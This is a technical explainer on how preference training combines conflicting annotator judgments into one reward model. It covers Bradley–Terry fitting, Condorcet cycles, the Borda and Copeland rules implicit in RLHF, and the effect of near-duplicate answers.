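# Conflicting preferences in alignment training: one reward model or several

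## How preference training works and where the conflicts come from

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward the answers that people like better. Before this stage, the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and it can produce good answers, useless ones and dangerous ones. Nobody has managed to write down a rule that tells them apart. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can define it. So developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the choices.

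Annotators, who are people or models standing in for them, often disagree about which answer is better. The usual method still fits a single reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt one number, to all their choices. Critics argue that this must turn the conflicts into a brittle compromise that fails some group of people or changes sharply when the mix of data or the strength of training changes. Several of them would use more than one reward model. How far they are right depends on the details of the training procedure and on the kind of conflict in the choices.

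### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model that has already been trained on good example answers. This model is called the starting policy, where "policy" means a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. For each prompt, developers draw two answers from the model, and an annotator picks the better one.

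Suppose four annotators compare the same pair of answers and three of them prefer answer a to answer b. The preference share, written P(a over b), is then 0.75. A soft label records that share, while a majority label records only that a won, so a vote of three to one looks the same as a vote of four to none. Majority labels are the common practice, and according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), several prominent deployments trained only on them. Information can also be lost earlier. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

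The next step is to fit the reward model, r. In practice this is usually the language model again, with a new final layer that puts out a single number. To connect numbers with votes, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference share of 50 percent, a gap of 1.1 gives 75 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Only gaps matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

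loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

With a soft label p for a over b, the loss on that pair becomes

loss = −p · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(b) − r(a))

If the reward model could set the two rewards freely, the loss with a soft label of 0.75 would be lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Entering all four votes as separate comparisons gives the same result. A majority label sets p to 1, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. Only the other comparisons, stopping training early, or an explicit penalty on large rewards will then limit the gap.

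Finally the developers optimize the policy, π, against the reward model. They do not simply maximize reward, because the reward model is only reliable for answers that resemble those in its training data. Instead they maximize

expected r − β · KL(π ‖ starting policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of how much more probable π makes them than the starting policy did. It is zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

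π(answer) = starting policy(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. In the three-to-one vote, the reward gap was log 3. If the two answers were equally probable at the start, then at β = 1 the trained policy produces a three times as often as b, which happens to match the vote. The ratio rises to nine to one at β = 0.5 and 59,049 to one at β = 0.1. At that point the policy almost never produces b, the answer a quarter of the annotators preferred, even though the reward model recorded the split perfectly. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but lowering β generally shifts the output toward the majority's answer. In the 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

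This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward of an answer becomes β · log(π(answer) / starting policy(answer)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. Developers can then put this expression into the logistic loss and adjust the policy directly.

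### Where conflicting labels come from

A preference share of 0.75 can come about in quite different ways.

One source of conflict is careless error. In one disputed comparison that Zhang and colleagues examined, the prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer invoked the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator in a hurry might well prefer that answer, and would presumably withdraw that vote once someone pointed out the mistake.

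People also disagree when neither side has overlooked anything. Another prompt in the collection is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Some annotators prefer the long list of considerations, and others prefer the short reply.

Conflicts also arise when values compete. In a third prompt, a user asks what concepts a video game about overthrowing the US government should include. An annotator thinking about helpfulness will favor the answer with ideas in it, while one thinking about harmlessness may favor the refusal, and the same person can feel drawn to both. Developers sometimes build this conflict into the data on purpose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted a model with both qualities. *Constitutional AI* (2022),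 a later paper that draws on their data, explains that crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one set of comparisons and the more harmless answer in a separate set. When the two sets are pooled, the labels can conflict even if every crowdworker followed the instructions exactly.

A vote count does not show which of these has happened. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) formalizes this with the term "hidden context", which means anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Let z stand for the hidden context and u(a, z) for how good answer a is given z. The preference share for a over b is then the probability, over random draws of z, that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half. The variable z can be a slip of attention, the annotator's identity, or the instruction to judge harmlessness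 instead of helpfulness, and averaging over z produces the same kind of number in each case.

Their example is an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families, and when the company asks whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, most prefer other content. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who needed to know about it. The conflict comes from income, the hidden context, rather than from annotator error.

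The right response to disagreement depends on its source. Collecting more votes helps against careless error, since independent slips tend to cancel, but on the necklace question it would only measure the split more precisely. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how language researchers model annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation, which contains nothing to learn, from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Developers usually read the Bradley–Terry model as treating disagreement as random, with one true reward and dissenting votes as noisy readings of it.

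Zhang and colleagues tested that reading by examining disputed pairs by hand in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a second dataset with human annotators. They attributed more than three quarters of the disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Verbosity played a part in 38 percent of the disputed MultiPref pairs they classified and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs (a pair could have several causes). Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. This is good evidence that noise doesn't explain all the disagreement, but weaker evidence about how much noise there is, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators. They could not detect an accidental click from the text, and since almost any two answers differ in length, they could have attributed a disagreement to verbosity when it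 had another cause.

### How much annotators disagree

Halpern and colleagues (2025) wanted reward models whose weighted votes match the share of annotators who chose each answer, so they needed datasets with several votes on each pair. They report the average majority share, which is the fraction of votes that went to the more popular answer, averaged over pairs.

| Dataset | Who voted | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
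|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | crowdworkers and domain experts | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | human annotators | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | ten reward models | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | human annotators | 7.56 | 84% |

The last column should not be read as a ranking, because a majority share computed from a handful of votes makes agreement look higher than it is. Four annotators tossing fair coins would average 69 percent, three would average 75 percent, and ten would average 62 percent. The HelpSteer2 figure is therefore in the range of coin tosses, and the MultiPref figure is below it. Yet Zhang and colleagues found agreement above chance in both datasets, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

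Tie votes are the most likely explanation for MultiPref. Halpern and colleagues did not count ties as votes for either answer, but the shares they list are multiples of one quarter and go as low as one quarter, as they would if ties still counted toward the total of four. If so, 63 percent overstates the conflict among annotators who preferred one answer.

The two higher figures are well above chance but have other limits. PersonalLLM's votes come from reward models, so its 76 percent measures how much ten reward models differ and is not direct evidence about people. Most comparisons in Reddit TL;DR have only one label, so the 84 percent is based on the 3,217 pairs with at least two.

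Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement of about 65 percent between human annotators on preference comparisons. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, that would mean a split of roughly 77 to 23. Even after setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, Zhang and colleagues counted 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 as disputed.

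### What context can and cannot resolve

Some of these disputes would go away if annotators knew more about the situation. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues think that annotators make non-basic judgments in many, perhaps most, comparisons. For example, an annotator might compare two answers to a question about the dose of a medicine, one that gives exact figures and one that urges the reader to see a doctor. Because the prompt doesn't say who is asking, helpfulness seems to favor the first answer and caution the second. If the annotator knew that the person asking was a doctor, most of the reason for caution would be gone, and the first answer would be better on both counts.

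The same paper shows that a reward model's error on an underspecified prompt is at most the sum of its error in judging answers once the context is known and the error from guessing the context wrongly. If a model judges well once it knows the context, much of the preference problem becomes one of finding out the context. The paper tests this ability with over 20,000 paired examples in which the preference between two answers reverses when the context changes. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, generated the examples, which were deliberately made easy to judge once the context is given. The dataset can therefore show whether a reward model pays attention to context, but not what fraction of real disputes context would settle.

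More context would not resolve every disagreement between annotators. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt of someone whose friend has shared a conspiracy theory. One answer recommends calmly explaining why the theory is wrong and offering trustworthy sources. The other recommends empathy and questions, since people rarely change their beliefs in an argument. Even if two annotators had read every detail about the friend, the theory and the history of the friendship, they might still prefer different answers, because one cares more about correcting a falsehood and the other about keeping the peace.

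In the formalism of Siththaranjan and colleagues, an annotator's own values are just more context. Treating values this way works well for predicting votes and for giving each person the answer they prefer. It doesn't help when one answer has to serve people with different values, or when the system knows nothing about the person asking. A rough demographic profile won't supply the missing information, since meaningful differences persist even among people of similar background, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

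### Four things called "a single model"

Objections to "a single model" can be aimed at four different things, and an objection to one of them need not touch the others.

Preference training usually aims to learn one scalar reward, which gives each answer a single score that is the same for everybody. These scores are ordered, so if answer a scores above b and b scores above c, then a must score above c, however people voted between a and c.

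A pairwise preference model is also a single network, but it takes both answers at once and outputs P(a over b) directly. It can represent a case where one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that optimize a policy against such pairwise preferences without a scalar reward. The model's output is still a share of the whole population and doesn't show who was in the minority.

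The policy is the model that users talk to. It is a probability distribution over answers, so one policy can give answer a on some occasions and answer b on others. Developers can combine several reward models to train one policy or train a separate policy for each, so the number of policies is a separate decision from the number of rewards. DPO blurs the distinction between policy and reward somewhat, because every policy it trains has an implicit scalar reward.

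Finally, one network can take information about the user as input, such as a profile, a written instruction or a record of earlier choices. It has a single set of weights, but its reward depends on the user as well as the answer, so in effect it contains many rewards. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model of this type, and its predictions were closer to the reference labels when it was given the relevant context. Wu and Bodhwani caution that accurately predicting one user's preferences does not by itself establish that a model represents the disagreement in a population.

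## When one score can reproduce all pairwise preferences

A scalar reward scores all the answers to a prompt on a single scale, and these scores may or may not fit people's pairwise choices. The fit is loose if, in every pair, the answer that most annotators prefer gets the higher score. It is exact if the gaps between scores also match the preference shares, so that when 69 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, the gap between the two scores corresponds to a 69 percent preference.

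With only two answers, some reward gap matches any preference share short of unanimity. Two equal scores capture an even split perfectly, although Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) write in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that pairs with a share near one half "cannot be perfectly captured by Bradley-Terry models". Unless a preference is unanimous, the data can conflict with a single score only when there are at least three answers.

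### Agreeing with every majority

Suppose three annotators rank three answers, best first, as abc, bca and cab. A majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. A score r that agreed with all three majorities would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each annotator's preferences are consistent, as they are here.

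If developers fit a reward model to these votes, with each pair compared equally often, all three answers get the same score. The gaps r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) always add up to zero. Because the logistic loss is convex in the gap, its average over the three pairs is lowest when all three gaps are zero. The fitted model therefore predicts 50 percent for every pair, where the true share is 67 percent. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a predictor that used the true shares.

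Majority labels lead to the same equal scores, so the reward model scores the answers as it would for three people with no preference among them. Equal rewards cancel out when developers optimize the policy, so the three answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the starting policy, however small β is.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if no pair is tied, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the answers contain no Condorcet cycle. The example already shows that a cycle rules out such a score. If there is no cycle, we can construct the score by starting from any answer and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current one. This walk can never return to an earlier answer, so it must stop at an answer that beats all the others. That answer gets the top score,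 and we repeat the process with the rest. The theorem doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry or any other formula linking scores to shares.

Checking answers three at a time is also enough to detect any cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three answers.

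Two groups of annotators can produce a cycle if their votes are noisy. If each group voted as a block, the larger one would win every pair. Suppose 40 percent of annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards 8, 4 and 0 for a, b and c, and 60 percent follow it with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Then a beats b with 55 percent, b beats c with 55 percent, and c beats a with 53 percent. The smaller group almost unanimously prefers a to b and b to c, which is enough to decide those pairs. Its support for a over c can hardly be any higher, while support for c in the larger group rises to 88 percent. If the two groups were equally large, there could be no cycle, because the majority would always prefer the answer with the higher average reward.

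### Matching the strength of preferences

An exact fit is harder to get. Write odds(a, b) for P(a over b) divided by P(b over a), so a share of 75 percent gives odds of 3. Under Bradley–Terry these odds equal exp(r(a) − r(b)), and multiplying them along a chain cancels the reward in the middle:

odds(a, b) · odds(b, c) = odds(a, c)

Scores that match all the shares exist exactly when every three answers satisfy this condition. Each answer's score can then be set to the logarithm of its odds against one fixed answer.

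One score can fail to reproduce all pairwise preferences even when no two annotators rank the answers in opposite orders. This can happen, for example, when half the annotators have rewards 4, 2 and 0 for answers a, b and c, and the other half are indifferent.

| Pair | Half with rewards 4, 2, 0 | Indifferent half | Everyone | Best single Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
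| b over c | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| a over c | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 77.9% |

The odds are 2.23 for each neighboring pair, so a score that matched both would put the odds of a over c at their product, 4.97, which is a share of 83 percent. The true odds are only 2.86, or 74 percent, because the indifferent half stays at 50 percent however far apart the answers are. The best single fit spreads the error over all three pairs. It still ranks the answers correctly, and its average loss is only about 0.6 percent above that of a predictor that uses the true shares.

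A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is thus not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an equivalent condition, that the product of the three shares must be the same in both directions around the triangle. Its example has two equal groups with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The groups agree on the whole order and on one of the gaps, but the condition still fails, though only slightly. The odds for the two neighboring pairs multiply to 11.29, while the odds for the remaining pair are 11.00. A score that matched the neighboring pairs would therefore be off by a fifth of a percentage point on the remaining one. The proof shows that exact fits are rare when people differ, but not whether the misfit is large enough to matter, and in both examples it is modest.

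Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a paper that proposes a mixture of reward models, make a stronger-sounding claim. They show that a single Bradley–Terry model has an "irreducible error" when annotators come from several groups, however flexible the reward function is. They assume K groups, each with a group share of at least ρ on every prompt. Let p_k be the probability that group k prefers the first answer, and let H be the average loss of an ideal predictor that knows which group each annotator belongs to. For a single pair of answers, their argument gives

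loss ≥ H + 2 · ρ · K · (variance of p_k across the groups)

A reward model can match every overall preference share and still have the irreducible error. If two groups of equal size prefer a to b with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the overall share preferring a is 50 percent, and a reward model that scores a and b equally reproduces it exactly. Its loss is 0.693, compared with 0.325 for a predictor that knows the group. The bound gives a minimum loss of 0.645 for a single reward model.

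The proof assumes only that the single model predicts the same probability for every group. It therefore also applies to a pairwise preference model, or to a mixture of several reward models with no information about who is voting. In the example with the indifferent half, the best-fitting single score has a loss about 0.123 higher than a predictor that knows the group. Roughly 97 percent of this excess comes from not knowing the group, and 3 percent from the Bradley–Terry formula. The theorem is a good argument for finding out something about the annotator or the user, but it is not evidence that several scores predict anonymous votes much better than one.

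The printed theorem averages p_k over pairs of answers before taking the variance. If both answers are independent draws from the same policy, as the paper assumes, this average is one half for every group by symmetry, so the variance term is zero. Omitting the averaging step avoids this problem and gives the bound for a single pair.

### How likely a cycle is

A single score may get the strength of preferences only slightly wrong, but it cannot reproduce a cycle, so the frequency of cycles matters. If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations form a cycle, or about 1 in 18. Liu and colleagues also consider a large population and draw the proportions holding each ranking at random. About 6 percent of their draws produce a cycle.

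These chances are for three answers, but a language model can produce far more. Liu and colleagues prove that with n answers and at least three annotators who rank them independently and uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. Splitting the answers into separate groups of three makes this result plausible. With three annotators, each group has an independent 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is no less than 43 percent for 30 answers and 89 percent for 120. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also form among answers from different groups.

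Under uniformly random rankings, a brilliant answer and gibberish are equally likely to come first. The paper relaxes this assumption with the Luce model, in which every answer has a positive weight. An annotator picks a top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next in the same way from those that remain, and so on. The exponential bound still holds if all weights stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of answers grows, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

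Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that models trained by RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. That goes too far, because in both theorems a single score fits the underlying population perfectly. Shirali and colleagues note that rankings drawn in this way produce pairwise preference shares that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of an answer's weight as its reward. Uniformly random rankings produce shares of exactly 50 percent, which equal scores reproduce. The cycles come from counting majorities in a finite panel. If the panel is a sample of the people who matter, its cycles are sampling error, and a single reward model fitted to enough votes would correctly smooth them out. If the panel members are the only people who matter, the cycles are real. The 6 percent figure, by contrast, describes cycles in whole populations.

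Shared opinions make cycles in a panel much rarer. If three answers have weights of 9, 3 and 1, annotators prefer each answer to the next one down three times out of four, and the chance that three annotators form a cycle falls from 1 in 18 to about 1 in 120. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, it is about 1 in 14,000. Increasing the panel to 101 annotators lowers the chance to below one in a million for weights of 9, 3 and 1. The theorem remains true in all these cases, but the number of answers needed to make a cycle likely can become very large.

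Agreement breaks up cycles in whole populations too. In the population split evenly among abc, bca and cab, the cycle disappears once more than a quarter of all people adopt the ranking abc and the rest stay evenly divided. People don't have to agree on a ranking if they disagree along only one dimension. Suppose the answers differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Then nobody ranks the medium answer of any three last. If short beats medium, a majority puts short above medium. Everyone in that majority also puts medium above long, because they don't rank medium last. They therefore put short above long, so long cannot beat short and complete the cycle. The same reasoning excludes the cycle in the other direction, and if no three answers form a cycle, no larger number can.

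Verbosity was a factor in many of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined, so this case is plausible. If annotators also weigh tone, caution and accuracy, their preferences no longer lie on one dimension, and a single score is no longer guaranteed to reproduce them all.

The number of serious candidates also affects how likely a cycle is. Most possible answers to a prompt are either hopeless or near copies of other answers. Hopeless answers break the assumption of bounded weights, and a cycle among near copies matters little in practice. Four serious candidates form only four groups of three, so even three annotators with uniformly random rankings would produce a cycle at most 22 percent of the time.

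Some cycles are also harmless for choosing an answer. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 percent, while the fourth beats all of them with 51 to 53 percent. No score can agree with every majority here, but a score can still put the fourth answer on top. (Whether the usual fit does so is another matter, because it orders answers by their Borda scores, or average shares against randomly drawn alternatives.)

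If annotators rank answers at random, such an overall winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, a hundredfold increase in answers makes a winner roughly ten times less likely, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper confirms the predicted rate in simulations that favor one answer, but the favored answer's weight is at most 1.65 times that of the others. Annotators would then prefer it to any given alternative at most about 62 percent of the time, which is weak agreement if the alternatives include bad answers.

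### Cycles in actual comparisons

Theory alone can't determine how common cycles are, because that depends almost entirely on how much people agree. The abstract of *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a new training algorithm, refers to "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice" but gives no rate. Several papers have looked for cycles in real data or built them from it, but their voters were not a panel of human annotators.

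*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers took prompts with at least three answers and switched the criterion from pair to pair. Answer a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on honesty. They kept only the cases that formed a cycle, which gave them four test sets of 216 to 363 instances. This shows how easily cycles can arise when a dataset mixes instructions, as it does when developers pool helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The counts don't show how common cycles are, because the researchers selected for them.

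The cycles in these test sets are also stronger than disagreement among consistent people could produce. Anyone who ranks a, b and c can agree with at most two of the three statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a". So if the same population votes on all three pairs, the shares agreeing with each statement add up to at most 200 percent. In the test sets each pair has only one label, so the shares in a cycle add up to 300 percent. A total well above 200 percent in a real dataset would point to a criterion that changes between pairs, or to different people voting on different pairs.

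Some models can represent cycles of any strength, but fitting them comes with weaker guarantees. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce intransitive preferences. When the log-likelihood is concave, as Bradley–Terry's is in the rewards, a procedure that keeps improving the fit will end at the best one. The paper's alternative gives each item several independent random scores and decides each comparison by majority vote among them. Three scores per item are enough to match any pairwise probabilities among three items. Losing concavity matters less for language models than it might seem, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights anyway.

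*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance metrics as voters and language models as candidates, using data from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, the researchers formed panels of three from six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length. They then looked for three models that formed a cycle, with a majority of the panel preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, so competing criteria can evidently produce cycles in data that wasn't designed to contain them. But the figure is a poor measure of how common cycles are, because each subject had 20 possible panels, each with many possible trios of models, and a single cycle was enough to count the subject.

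A single language model used as an annotator can also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models that make forced choices between items from a fixed set and, over repeated comparisons, prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. According to the paper, a model may switch between several orderings, each of them consistent, and the cycle appears when researchers pool the choices. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models can then recover the separate orderings. So when developers use a model in place of human annotators, a cycle in the labels doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree.

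None of these results shows how often human majorities cycle over chatbot answers. Measuring this requires at least three answers per prompt, votes on every pair, and enough annotators to distinguish a real majority from a chance one. Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so they cannot contain a cycle or violate the odds condition. A reward model free to set the two scores for each prompt could reproduce any vote share recorded in such data except a unanimous one.

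## How a single reward model settles a conflict

Even when the majorities don't form a cycle, training may not find the score that agrees with all of them. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story. Answer A is blunt criticism, answer B mixes criticism with encouragement, and answer C is only praise. From best to worst, 55 percent of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A.

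Fitting one reward model to conflicting preferences amounts to applying a voting rule, but not necessarily majority rule. For example, suppose 55 percent of people prefer A to both B and C, while everyone prefers B to C. Ranking A first, B second and C third would agree with every majority, but a reward model fitted to the preference shares ranks B first.

### Why the fit follows the Borda score

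For a single pair with preference share p, the loss depends only on the gap d = r(a) − r(b), and its slope is

slope = σ(d) − p

This is the share the reward model predicts minus the true share. If the model underestimates the support for a, raising r(a) lowers the loss, and if it overestimates the support, lowering r(a) does. But an answer has the same reward in all its comparisons, so training has to balance its errors against different opponents. At the minimum of the loss these errors cancel out. If all pairs are equally common, then for every answer a

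average of σ(r(a) − r(z)) = average of P(a over z)

Both averages run over all candidate answers z, and an answer counts as tied with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda score of a. (Including the tie moves all the scores toward one half without changing their order, so the scores below leave it out.)

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every answer, and it increases with t because σ does. By the equation, the Borda score of a equals f(r(a)), so rewards and Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

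| Answer | Preference shares | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 55% over B, 55% over C | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B (mixed) | 45% over A, 100% over C | 0.725 | 1.52 |
| C (praise) | 45% over A, 0% over B | 0.225 | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that 37 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 73 percent prefer A to C and 82 percent prefer B to C. Each of these predictions is off by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel out in each answer's average win rate. If the starting policy was equally likely to produce A and B, the trained policy produces B 1.7 times as often as A at β = 1, and about 200 times as often at β = 0.1.

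Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for RLHF, but the underlying equation is much older. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's paper on evaluating tournament results. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training applies such a rule even when developers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

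The result assumes that developers know the preference share for every pair and that the model can give each answer any score. In practice, a reward model learns from a few votes on a small fraction of the possible pairs and computes all its scores with the same parameters. If unanimous preferences leave the loss without a minimum, developers can add a penalty of (λ/2) · r² for each answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the Borda score then equals λ · r(a) plus the average predicted share. This sum still increases with the reward, so the order stays the same.

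### What majority labels change

Majority labels turn a 55 percent share into 100 percent and a 45 percent share into zero. The derivation still holds with a penalty on large rewards, but the averages are now 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so A comes first. An answer's average is now the fraction of its pairwise contests that it wins. Ranking answers by this fraction is called the Copeland rule, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers apply it implicitly whenever they reduce the votes to majority labels before fitting the reward model.

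If there are no ties or cycles, the Copeland order agrees with every majority, because each answer wins one more contest than the next. Developers who discard the strength of each preference therefore get the majority's order, but even a minority of 49 percent then has no influence on the order of a pair. Developers who keep the strength may not get the majority's order.

The difference between labels explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares training reward models to computing Copeland winners rather than Borda winners. In its example, every preference is either all-or-nothing or exactly tied, so the Borda and Copeland orders are the same if a tie counts as half a win.

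Many datasets have only one vote per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This holds for the recorded votes because the only vote on a pair is also the majority vote, but it may not match the majority of the population. Suppose a different random annotator judges each of the three pairs in the story example. Then A wins both its comparisons only 30 percent of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 45 percent of the time, and the votes form a cycle in the remaining 25 percent. A neural network trained on many similar pairs will also average over their single votes to some extent, which probably brings its order closer to the Borda order again.

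### Broad acceptability against majority support

When every annotator ranks all n answers, an answer's Borda score is (n − average rank) / (n − 1), so the answer with the lowest average rank wins. B wins with an average rank of 1.55, against 1.9 for A. A loses because 45 percent of annotators rank it below both of its rivals, while nobody ranks B last. With these two rankings, A would win only if more than two thirds of the annotators ranked it first.

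*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red gets seven pairwise votes and blue gets six, so red has the higher Borda score even though most people like blue best. The paper describes this outcome as counterintuitive.

There is a reasonable case for choosing B, though. If one answer has to serve everybody, it makes sense to choose one that everybody finds acceptable. B is every annotator's first or second choice, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda winners as compromises to which no subgroup strongly objects. A majority vote between A and B also ignores relevant information in the votes on C, which show that A's opponents dislike A enough to prefer empty praise.

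Critics of the Borda count object first that rankings don't record how much people care. The 45 percent might find all three answers about equally good, while the 55 percent might find anything but blunt criticism nearly useless. The Borda scores would be the same, so the winner may not be the answer that does the most good overall. Critics also object that the rule favors bland answers over distinctive ones, which attract strong support and strong opposition. In the example, most annotators asked for blunt criticism, and the trained model mostly gives them something softer.

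Another problem is that the compromise depends on which answers are candidates. If the developers remove C, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and C was nobody's first choice. The result also depends on how often each candidate appears, because the Borda score weights opponents by frequency. B beats A as soon as C makes up more than 10 percent of the answers drawn for comparison. Developers often draw these answers from the starting policy, so how often that model flatters can determine whether the trained model criticizes bluntly, even if the trained model never flatters anyone.

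This dependence also gives annotators a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In the story example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If a little over 35 percent of all annotators did so (just under two thirds of A's supporters), B's score would drop below 0.55 and A would win. With majority labels they would have no need to lie, because A already wins.

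### Near-duplicate answers

A language model asked for several answers often gives the same answer in different words. Suppose the candidates include a second version of C that praises the story in slightly different terms, and that annotators regard the two versions as equally good. B's advantage over C now counts twice, so the fitted gap between B and A grows from 0.53 to 1.00 even though no one's opinion has changed. At β = 0.1, the trained policy would favor B over A by more than 20,000 to one, up from about 200 to one.

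Copies of A have the opposite effect. With nine versions of A and one each of B and C, every version of A has a Borda score of 0.51 and B has 0.505, so A comes first. Majority labels don't fully solve the problem either. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each answer has one win. Adding an exact copy of b breaks the tie, because a then has two wins and the others have one each.

Procaccia and colleagues propose a requirement, robustness to approximate clones, that would rule out this behavior. When developers add an answer that is almost identical to an existing one, the two should get almost the same reward and the rewards of all other answers should barely change. They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet this requirement. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch, and someone could add them deliberately to influence the result.

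The proposed fix weights each answer by how much it differs from the other candidates. The method represents every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. A candidate's weight is the probability that it is the nearest candidate to a random point in that space. The method then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both answers. If A, B and C started with a weight of one third each, the two versions of C would get one sixth each, and the gap between B and A would return to 0.53.

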